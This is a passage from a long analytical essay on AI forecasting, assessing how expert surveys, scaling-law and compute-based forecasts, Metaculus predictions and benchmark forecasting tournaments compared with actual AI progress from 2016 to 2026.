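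The simplest explanation is that many of them had no settled view. When the 2016 team asked how much they had thought about the timing of HLMI, a third said little or very little. Scott Alexander points out in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023) that many were specialists in areas like computer vision or robot arms and had probably never considered the question in those terms. People who haven't considered a question make up an answer when asked, and small cues in the wording can change that answer a lot.

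The answers weren't arbitrary, however. In Walsh's survey, people who gave later dates for HLMI also tended to name fewer occupations, from a list of 70, as likely to be at risk from automation within two decades, as you would expect if both answers reflected a general sense of how fast the field was moving. The 2016 questions were also prepared with care. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the team had people think aloud while they took trial versions, and deliberately used several wordings to see whether answers would change. The *FAQ* advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates. On this evidence, a median of 2061 reflects a loosely held impression that human-level AI was some decades away, and the difference between 2050 and 2070 carries little information.

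Asking the same people twice gave a similar result. Zhang and colleagues went back to all 352 respondents from 2016 and could match 49 of them. Their date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people the change could be chance. But the new sample in 2019 gave earlier dates than the 2016 sample for 13 of 18 narrower milestones, and moved the date for an AI-written best-seller 25 years earlier. Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between a person's dates for the milestones and that person's date for HLMI, so respondents apparently didn't base their HLMI forecasts on their milestone forecasts.

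### Levermore's score for the 2016 milestones

The 2016 team also asked about 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. Each respondent saw four, chosen at random. In early 2023 Patrick Levermore, a researcher at the organisation Rethink Priorities, scored the median answers. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, worked as follows:

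1. He used only the answers from people who had named the years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance.
2. Since a task could count as feasible up to a year before anyone did it, he compared what AI had publicly done by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey, with the forecasts for five and a half years.
3. He rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability in the question. If people gave a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, he entered 10%.
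4. He judged whether each milestone had happened and calculated the Brier score.

By his estimate, the respondents expected about nine milestones to have happened, and he judged that ten had. He first published a score of 0.19, then raised it to 0.21 two days later after changing his verdict on two milestones. He also scored imaginary respondents who gave different dates.

| Forecasts | Brier score |
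|---|---|
| Every milestone 1.5 times as far away | 0.26 |
| Every milestone 1.2 times as far away | 0.25 |
| As the respondents gave them | 0.21 |
| Every milestone 1.2 times closer | 0.24 |
| Every milestone 1.5 times closer | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled at random among the milestones | 0.31 |

Levermore concluded that the experts had done fairly well and that people should move their own views slightly towards the experts' forecasts on open questions. The table supports him on the overall pace, since moving all the dates earlier or later makes the score worse.

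The score of 0.21 is weaker evidence that respondents could pick which milestones would come first. Ten of the 32 milestones were reached, so someone who gave each a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21, without knowing anything about them. That person would need to know the total in advance. The respondents did not, and they deserve credit for getting it nearly right. The poor score for shuffled dates is weak evidence of better judgement, because it comes from one random draw, and the average shuffle would score about 0.27.

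In Levermore's summary, AI had moved faster than the respondents expected in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. Of the ten milestones that had been reached, the respondents had thought six unlikely by then, including writing simple Python programs and answering open-ended questions. Interpolating between the years they named gives each of the six a chance of roughly 14% to 24%. They had also expected machines to master the video game Angry Birds and to fold laundry by then, but neither had happened.

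With only 32 questions, the verdict on a single milestone can noticeably change the result. Nearly all of the rise from 0.19 to 0.21 came from one milestone, explaining a machine's moves in a computer game in terms a layman can follow. Levermore thought the true number of achieved milestones could be anywhere from 7 to 15.

### Disputed verdicts

The Atari milestone required a machine to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games with no game-specific knowledge. Zhang and colleagues counted it as met in March 2020, when DeepMind's program Agent57 beat the standard human benchmark. Levermore did not count it as met in 2023, and neither did Alexander.

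Another milestone in the survey was writing a history essay that would get high marks in secondary school and pass plagiarism detectors. Three months after ChatGPT came out, Levermore judged it not yet achieved because he could find only middling grades. One reader of his post had a history teacher mark a ChatGPT essay on whaling and the industrial revolution, the survey team's own example. The teacher gave it 5 out of 9, a solid pass but not a high mark. Alexander, writing a few months later, counted the milestone as achieved in 2023, the year of the median forecast.

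A stricter standard for counting a milestone as met can change whether the forecasts look too optimistic or too pessimistic. Zhang and colleagues preferred to count milestones that somebody had publicly achieved, rather than ones that were merely feasible. By January 2022 they counted two successes where the 2016 answers implied about four, which suggests slight over-optimism. For almost the same date, Levermore counted ten where he thought the answers implied nine. Neither difference is large enough to show that the forecasts were biased.

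### Alexander's reading

Alexander scored the milestones himself and at first judged the forecasts even more favourably than Levermore had, calling their accuracy "mind-boggling". By his count, the respondents had predicted six milestones too early and six too late. Only the Angry Birds milestone had not been reached by the year when they thought it 90% likely to have been reached.

Alexander changed his mind because, when AI Impacts repeated the questions in 2022, respondents gave late dates even for milestones that AI had already reached. He suspects that people base their forecasts on how hard a task sounds. In 2016 they put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, medium ones five to ten years away and hard ones about fifty, and in 2022 they did much the same. He compares this with Platt's Law, the joke, named after the writer Charles Platt, that human-level AI is always about thirty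 years away. If he is right, the 2016 respondents did well because the usual forecast for a medium-sounding task happened to match AI's progress over the next few years.

He tested the idea by checking how far the dates moved between the two surveys, which were six years apart. The dates would have moved six years later if people always forecast the same number of years ahead, and not at all if they had a fixed date in mind. The median change was three years.

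The 2019 survey gives mixed support to Alexander's theory. If respondents had kept the milestones a fixed distance away, the dates would have been about three years later than in 2016. Most were earlier, so those respondents were reacting to progress. Their forecast for human-level AI fit the theory much better. It moved from 2058 to 2060 in just over three years, even though the newer definition was easier to meet. The habit of predicting a fixed distance may therefore be a bigger problem for the distant forecast than for the near ones, which are the only ones anyone has been able to score.

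### Three milestones that were open in early 2023

The school essay was the closest to being met. Levermore thought that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, probably met the standard, but he kept to his cut-off and did not change his score. That agrees with Alexander's date and with the 2016 median.

The 2016 respondents gave a two-legged robot an even chance of beating the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres of city streets by 2026. In April 2025, 21 humanoid robots started a half-marathon in Beijing and six finished, according to Mukherjee's *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* (2026). All six took more than two and a half hours, and operators had to guide them. On 19 April 2026, a robot called Flash ran the same event in 50 minutes and 26 seconds while steering itself. The human record for the half-marathon is 57 minutes and 20 seconds,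 according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026).

At Flash's average pace, 5 kilometres would take just under 12 minutes, which is faster than any person has run that distance. The 2016 question was about feasibility, so the exact race didn't need to be held. Humanoid robots have also become faster over short distances. In August 2026 one ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, as ABC News reported in *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026). The median forecast for the race was right to within a few months, though in 2025 it would have looked like another overly optimistic forecast about robots.

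The Putnam competition is a six-hour mathematics exam for North American undergraduates. The 2016 respondents gave AI a 10% chance of matching its best entrants by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2051. In December 2025 AxiomProver, a system that writes proofs a computer can check, solved all twelve of that year's problems. Axiom, its developer, describes the attempt in *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026).

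It solved eight of them within the exam time and the other four over the following days. The best student scored 110 out of 120, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition*. Eight complete solutions are worth 80 points, so the system was behind the best student when time ran out and ahead of every student once it had solved all twelve problems. The 2016 wording does not mention a time limit. If the later solutions count, the milestone came about 25 years before the median date and more than five years before the date by which respondents gave it a 10% chance. The 2019 sample was more accurate because it had already brought its forecast forward by 29 years.

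These three results also bear on which form of question gives better forecasts. In 2016, some respondents gave probabilities for the next ten years, a period that ended in mid-2026. Their median probabilities imply that about 13 of the 32 milestones would be feasible by then. Interpolating between the years that the other respondents named gives 18 or 19. Levermore's ten, plus the essay, the race and the Putnam, already make 13, without reassessing the remaining 19. If even a few of those have become feasible since 2023, the people who gave probabilities were too cautious. The people who named years would be right if five or six have.

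The Putnam result is the most relevant of the three to forecasts of human-level AI, because respondents had put it decades away. They were roughly right about what would happen within ten years but badly wrong about this more distant achievement. The result shows that these respondents could assign a low probability to an achievement that was not far off. But it is a single case, in a subject where a computer can check every answer, so it doesn't show that the 2061 forecast for human-level AI is wrong by a similar amount.

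## How scaled language models and multi-task agents changed expectations, 2020 to 2023

The researchers surveyed in the 2010s had little to base a date for human-level AI on beyond how hard each task sounded. From 2020, research on scaling showed that language models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power, so forecasters could use spending trends to estimate a date. Other research showed that one system could handle many unrelated tasks, which mattered because every survey definition of human-level AI requires a wide range of abilities.

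### The scaling laws

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a piece of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large amount of text. A model that typically gives the right token a probability of one in ten has a loss of about 2.30.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. They found that the loss follows a power law in the number of parameters *N*, the number of training tokens *D* and the amount of computing power *C*:

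$$L(N)=\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D)=\left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095} \qquad L(C)=\left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

The constants with the subscript *c* come from fitting the curves to the data. Each of the first two formulas applies when its own quantity is the only one limiting the model's performance. The third applies when the developer divides the available compute optimally between a larger model and more training.

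Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. A loss of 2.30 would fall to about 2.18, so the model would typically give the right token a probability of one in 8.9 instead of one in ten. The loss falls even more slowly as compute increases. Ten times as much compute cuts the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

These gains were small but remarkably regular. The trends held over more than six orders of magnitude with no sign of levelling off, and the shape of the network hardly mattered. A forecaster could therefore estimate the loss of an unbuilt model from its developer's budget. The formulas don't show how low the loss must be for a model to do a particular job, so every forecast that relies on scaling has to include a guess about this.

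Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers on how to spend a larger budget. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model about 5.5 times as large but only 1.8 times as much data. Developers largely followed this advice, training ever larger models on roughly 300 billion tokens each. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained over 400 models at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and concluded that the advice was wrong. They fitted this formula:

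$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*E* is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second term is the penalty for too small a model, and the third is the penalty for too little data. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, so with a fixed amount of compute, a developer can reduce one penalty only by increasing the other. The best model size grows as compute to the power β/(α + β). The two exponents turned out to be similar, so this power is close to a half, and parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, the best model should be about three times as large and trained on about three times as much data.

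Hoffmann and colleagues traced the earlier error partly to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how strongly a model adjusts its parameters at each stage of training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, which made shorter runs look worse than they would have with a schedule suited to their length. Most of their models were also small. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) adds that Kaplan and colleagues did not count the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which make up a large share of a small model.

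To test the correction, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but over four times as much training data. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla's score was already higher than a panel of forecasters had expected for June 2023. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the analysis, found that one of the three original methods had produced implausibly narrow confidence intervals, but a corrected fit still supported the main conclusion.

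The correction had mixed implications for forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. Developers could get a better model from the chips they already had, but they would need far more text. By the new estimates, a model with a trillion parameters needs 21 trillion tokens, seventy times as many as Gopher used. The correction was also an early sign that better methods could replace a good deal of compute, which made compute alone a less reliable guide to progress.

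### GPT-3's ability to learn from examples

A lower loss matters only if it makes a model better at something people care about. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) examined whether it does, using GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any comparable earlier model.

Before GPT-3, developers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which meant training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead put instructions and typically 10 to 100 worked examples into the model's input text, without changing its parameters. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last score matched or beat those of the best fine-tuned systems that also answered without looking anything up.

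GPT-3 could also unscramble words and do three-digit arithmetic. Examples in the prompt helped large models more than small ones across 42 benchmarks. These results were directly relevant to forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which in the AI Impacts surveys covers every task. Building HLMI would be almost endless work if each task needed its own dataset and training. GPT-3's results suggested that developers could get many abilities at once by making one model larger.

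GPT-3 did poorly at judging whether one sentence follows from another and on some tests of reading comprehension. Some test questions had probably been in its training data, though Brown and colleagues found that this made little difference on most benchmarks. They also left open whether GPT-3 learned a new task from its prompt or only recognised one from its training. If it mostly recognised tasks, its good results on familiar kinds of question are a poor guide to how well it would do new kinds of work.

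### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the most detailed attempt to turn compute trends into a date. Her draft report of 2020, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, concerned "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is a different target from the survey definitions, since it depends on AI's effects and not on a list of tasks. The model works in four steps:

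1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does. Cotra's central figure was about 10^15 operations per second.
2. Use biology to estimate how much compute it would take to train a transformative system. Each comparison is an "anchor". A person's first thirty years last about 10^9 seconds, so the brain does about 10^24 operations in that time. Repeating the whole of evolution would take about 10^41. Most of the other anchors lie between these and assume a neural network that does about as much computation as the brain, with its training needs estimated from scaling trends.
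3. Give each anchor a weight according to how plausible it seems, which produces a probability distribution over the compute required.
4. Project how much a developer could afford in each year, allowing for cheaper chips, larger budgets and more efficient algorithms. The probability of transformative AI by that year is the probability that the affordable amount is enough.

Cotra's median date was about 2050. Earlier forecasters who reasoned from the brain's computing power, such as Hans Moravec, mainly estimated when a computer would match the brain's speed. Cotra instead estimated how much computation it would take to train a system with the brain's abilities, which can be far more than it takes to run one.

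The main weakness is that the anchors span 17 orders of magnitude, so the date depends heavily on how they are weighted, which is a matter of judgement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of AI, objected in 2021 that machines need not use computation as brains do, which would make even a careful comparison uninformative. Cotra's defenders could reply that forecasters need a starting point and that the model shows which assumptions matter.

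In August 2022 Cotra moved her median ten years earlier, to about 2040, and raised her probability of human-level AI by 2036 from about 15% to about 35%. She did so partly because she had lowered the bar to AI that could automate enough research to speed up its own development, and she thought training on short tasks might be enough to reach it. She also mentioned that deep learning had kept improving with scale and that some results had come surprisingly quickly.

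Both of Cotra's dates could still prove right, but her compute estimates can already be compared with actual training runs. Anthropic stated in December 2026 that it had trained most of the year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, which is less than a hundred times the 10^24 of a human lifetime and fifteen orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. If models of this kind turn out to be transformative, the compute required was near the bottom of Cotra's range, and her median date was too late mainly because she gave the higher anchors so much weight.

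### Gato

GPT-3 could read and write but could not see or act. In May 2022 Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, introduced Gato, a DeepMind system that could chat, caption images, play Atari games and control a robot arm. It was a single network with 1.2 billion parameters, and the parameters were the same for every task. The researchers made this possible by turning every kind of data into tokens:

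- They split text into pieces from a vocabulary of 32,000, each with its own number.
- They cut images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and put the squares in reading order.
- Button presses became whole numbers from 0 to 1,023.
- They scaled continuous quantities, such as the angle of a robot's joint, to lie between −1 and 1, sorted them into 1,024 bins and gave the bins numbers above those for text.

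The tokens then formed one long sequence, and Gato learned to predict the next token, much as a language model does. Reed and colleagues counted its errors on text and actions but not on images. When Gato controlled a robot, it predicted the tokens for the next movement, the robot made the movement, and new camera images joined the sequence.

Gato reached at least half the expert score on more than 450 of its 604 tasks, about three-quarters. A score of 0% meant acting at random, and 100% meant matching the expert. The "expert" was usually another program, trained only for that task, whose recorded play Gato had learned to imitate, so these scores don't compare Gato with people. Reed and colleagues did make that comparison on Atari games, where Gato did at least as well as the average person in 23 of 51 games.

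The more important question for forecasters was whether learning one task helped with another. If it does, a broad system should find each new task easier to learn, making it much less difficult to cover all human work. Reed and colleagues tested this by leaving four tasks out of the training data, then fine-tuning a smaller version of Gato on a few demonstrations of each. They compared it with versions pretrained on less varied data or not pretrained at all.

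| New task | Effect of training on everything else |
|---|---|
| Swinging a pole upright | Best results of all the versions |
| Assembling parts with a simulated robot arm | Slightly the best, though training on text and images alone made results worse |
| Collecting apples in a simulated 3D world | No better than training on similar tasks alone |
| Boxing on Atari | Worse than no earlier training at all |

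Training on many tasks clearly helped in only one case, and it seems to have made Gato worse at Atari. A network of the same size trained on Atari alone matched or beat the average person in 44 games, nearly twice as many as Gato. The researchers suggested that a larger Gato might close the gap.

Results on a real robot looked better. After 500 demonstrations, Gato stacked a blue block on a green one in 60% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch. But Gato's earlier training had included stacking red blocks on blue ones, so the new task was a close variation. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a review of research on AI that acts in physical or simulated surroundings, also concluded that Gato did not fully benefit from shared training.

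### The Metaculus shift

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a question on when the first AGI will arrive. To count as AGI, a single system has to pass a long Turing test, assemble a model car, score highly on exam questions like those in MMLU and solve programming problems. In 2020 the community's median forecast was 50 years away, around 2070, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Within four years the median was about five years away. It has since moved slightly later, to 2033 as of February 2026.

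Part of the fall came in the spring of 2022, and people often link it to Gato. Gato fit the question unusually well because it could both converse and control a robot, but it performed far below the required level. Reed and colleagues described its conversation as often superficial or factually wrong, and the robot stacked one set of unfamiliar shapes in only 24.5% of attempts. A forecaster who already believed that one network could learn many tasks learned little from Gato about how soon such a network could assemble a model car.

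Two other results came out in the weeks before Gato. Chinchilla's MMLU score was relevant to the exam condition, which most language models had been far from meeting. Google's PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, handled hundreds of text tasks from a few examples each, which showed that scaling still brought gains. These two results were better grounds for an earlier date than Gato was, although forecasters may have reacted more to the publicity around Gato. The three releases came too close together to tell from timing alone how much each one affected the forecasts.

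General momentum explains the whole decline better than any one release, because the median kept falling long after Gato. Forecasters' interest in AI also seems to matter. In another forecasting exercise in 2022, 33 superforecasters used the Metaculus definition and gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2048. They had no special expertise in AI, and 80,000 Hours notes that their forecasts of growth in training compute have already proved wrong. Metaculus users are probably more interested in AI than most forecasters and may revise their forecasts more quickly in response to AI news.

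Surveys, prediction markets and compute-based forecasts all moved towards earlier dates in these years. Sarma and colleagues treat the methods as independent and so regard the agreement as a stronger signal. The methods are only partly independent, because the people behind all three were watching the same few AI models, and compute-based forecasts influenced many of the people who trade in the markets or answer the surveys.

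### "Sparks of AGI" and its critics

In March 2023, a Microsoft group led by Sébastien Bubeck went beyond forecasting AGI and argued in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an "early (yet still incomplete)" version of it. The group had tested an early version of the model, before its release, on problems in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other subjects.

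Critics mainly attacked the method. Gary Marcus complained that OpenAI had not disclosed the training data, so outsiders couldn't check whether GPT-4 had solved a problem or had seen something like it before. They also couldn't repeat the experiments, because the public version of GPT-4 was not the one Bubeck's group had used. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, and much of the evidence was individual examples the group had chosen itself. Bubeck's group acknowledged that its approach was informal and somewhat subjective.

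"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" also reported that GPT-4 made mistakes in simple arithmetic, struggled with problems that required planning several steps ahead, and did not learn from experience between conversations. This was well short of human level by any of the survey definitions, since no profession consists of answering separate questions. The paper's lasting value is its observation about the breadth of GPT-4's abilities, which ordinary users could soon confirm. It also raised the possibility that further progress would need a method beyond next-word prediction.

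### Whether scale is enough

In a survey of AI researchers published in 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society, 76% of 475 respondents said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The argument is that a model trained to predict text will get better at producing plausible text, but not necessarily at reasoning, planning or acting over long periods. A system that performs many tasks badly, as Gato did, does not provide those abilities either.

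The question in the AAAI survey was about the method, so a researcher could answer "unlikely" and still expect AGI within ten years by another route. The result also depends on what counts as a current approach. By 2025 the leading developers were no longer just training larger models on more text. They had added a long second stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever leads to success. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first widely known "reasoning model" of this kind, which worked through problems at length before answering.

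Evidence published in December 2026 shows how much this second stage can add. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported the loss of Anthropic's models after pretraining, the first stage, in which they learn to predict text. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, led the 2020 scaling research with Sam McCandlish. The table's figures come from a detailed account of his post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability score is Anthropic's own index, which combines many benchmarks.

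| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text, so the loss figures are comparable only within each company. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, yet their capability scores rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of them but scored 12 points below o3. A forecaster who relied only on the scaling law would have ranked these models' capabilities wrongly.

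The AAAI majority were therefore partly right. Bigger text predictors alone would probably have progressed more slowly, and developers did need another method, reinforcement learning. They added it to the same language models, which already had the broad knowledge that made it effective. This approach was not the fundamentally different kind of AI that some sceptics thought necessary.

The overall pace of progress fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models.

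A change that happens across the whole industry at the same time could still have another cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist writes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, as one would expect if large-scale reinforcement learning was the cause and Anthropic adopted it later. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to help from AI in its research, and both explanations could be true.

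Reinforcement learning also improved multi-task agents. Gato had only imitated recorded behaviour, so it had little chance to learn to recover from its own mistakes. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes a successor built from a language model that could process images. Its developers first trained it on demonstrations, but it rarely coped well with errors, so they then trained it in simulation with reinforcement learning. The agent could play games, operate software and control simulated robots. In one test it picked up objects in unfamiliar rooms with 83% success, better than a specialist system that had direct access to the simulator's data.

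Other groups have since taken a similar approach. *OmniActor* (2025) lists several agents that work both on computer screens and with robots, some of which use reinforcement learning. These agents are stronger evidence than Gato that one system can match specialists. They do not establish that the approach will extend to all human work, because reinforcement learning needs a way to tell success from failure, and in many jobs success is hard to define or takes months to observe.

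Pretraining still matters. The loss of Anthropic's best released model in November 2026 was 15% lower than that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, and capability scores rose a great deal over the same period. But loss and scores are only loosely related. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR estimated that OpenAI's loss fell four to ten times faster in 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, while its capability scores did not speed up as much. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, still wants developers to use loss as a common measure of a model's intelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one measure among several.

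### Algorithms and compute

Kaplan's post also revises the picture of 2020. He wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better ways of training a model rather than more computation, has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outside estimates of that number had usually been too high. Anthropic had earlier told a writer, in a note that Willison (2025) republished, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars.

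Training Gopher took about 5.8 × 10^23 operations in 2021, so a model just under the 10^26 mark used at most about 174 times as much compute. By the 2020 formula, that increase would lower the loss by no more than 23%. The extra compute can improve a model, but most of the improvement from Gopher to the Claude models of 2026 seems to come from other changes, including better data and reinforcement learning.

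Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies need it to run experiments, generate training data and do reinforcement learning. The 10^26 figure covers the training of one model, not the many trials that led to it, so a company could keep its largest training run at the same size and still need far more chips each year.

It is also difficult to separate the contributions of algorithms and compute. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many new algorithms help small models only a little and large ones much more. In his invented example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. The improvement would depend on both the idea and the compute, so no division of the credit between them would be uniquely correct.

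METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research and development. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more compute to test their additional ideas. In his model, progress depends on labour and research compute, and AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once he counts the extra compute separately.

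Forecasts like Cotra's can accommodate all this because they already include a term for algorithmic progress. She assumed that the compute needed for a given result would halve every two to three years. Forecasters expected to be able to project compute with some confidence, since chip prices and budgets are publicly recorded. If algorithms have contributed more, the date depends largely on algorithmic progress, which companies mostly keep private. Research compute may still partly predict that progress, in which case total spending on chips is a better guide than the size of the largest training run.

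## Forecasts made between 2021 and 2024, and how far progress outran them

From 2021, several organisers asked forecasters to predict scores on particular AI benchmarks a few years ahead, and many of those dates have now passed. These forecasts are easier to judge than those about the 2016 milestones, because a published score leaves little room for dispute about the outcome. AI Impacts also repeated its survey three times in these years, so we can compare how accurate people's short-term forecasts were with how their dates for human-level AI changed.

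### Steinhardt's contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that awards cash prizes for accurate forecasts. He asked for the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by the end of June each year from 2022 to 2025. One was MATH, a set of school mathematics contest problems that Steinhardt had helped to compile. The answers are numbers or expressions, not multiple choice, so a system gains little by guessing.

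At the time, the best system solved 6.9% of the problems. Each forecaster gave a probability distribution over possible scores, and the median of the combined distribution for June 2022 was 12.7%. For June 2025 it was just over 50%, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high. The best score in June 2022 was 50.3%, far into the upper tail of that year's distribution and about equal to the median forecast for June 2025.

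The low forecast was understandable. When Steinhardt and his colleagues introduced MATH, they estimated that if accuracy kept growing with size at the same rate, a language model would need around 10^35 parameters to reach 40%, more than half a trillion trillion times as many as GPT-3 had. Google's Minerva, the system that scored 50.3%, had 540 billion parameters. Its developers took the language model PaLM and trained it further on scientific papers and web pages full of mathematics. They then had it write out its reasoning before answering, and took the most common answer from many attempts. A forecaster could have projected the size of models accurately and still underestimated the score, because most of the gain came from how Google trained and used the model.

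The Hypermind forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, where Chinchilla had passed their median forecast for 2023 by the spring of 2022. But they overestimated progress on a benchmark that tests image classifiers on pictures altered to fool them.

Steinhardt made a second comparison in 2023, with more groups of forecasters and his own predictions for MATH and MMLU, which he had registered in July 2022, just after the first miss. This time the Metaculus community did best, with Steinhardt close behind, and the results fell well within both their ranges. Hypermind's forecasters did worst, mainly because they again underestimated progress on MMLU, where GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Forecasters could evidently correct for a miss they knew about, at least over a single year and on benchmarks where scores had already started to rise.

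### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a much larger exercise, ran from June 2022, when Google announced Minerva, to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. It brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats to humanity, including pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the participants on the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI. QuALITY tests how well a system understands long passages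 of text.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. The questions are far from independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have been too low on every one. The evidence therefore favours the experts by somewhere between the two or four to one from a single question and the roughly 65 to 1 that multiplying the four ratios would give if the questions were independent.

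Olympiad gold was the biggest surprise. The olympiad sets the world's best school students six problems over two days and requires full written proofs. Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard in July 2024, and AI systems reached gold in July 2025. Beforehand, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known writers on AI risk, had given gold about an 8% chance and at least a 16% chance respectively. Their exchange was the basis for *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad…?*, a question on the prediction market Manifold. The result favours Yudkowsky only modestly, because his probability was only about twice Christiano's. The tournament's experts gave almost the same probability as Christiano.

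Experts did better on AI, but across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields had nearly identical accuracy. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, around the third percentile.

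Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was enough to do slightly better than the no-change rule but not better than trend extrapolation. The rules did well because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. They would have done worse on questions about AI alone. Predicting no change on MATH would have been very inaccurate, and in 2021 a projection of the existing trend did little better.

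Green technology produced the opposite error.

| Quantity in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

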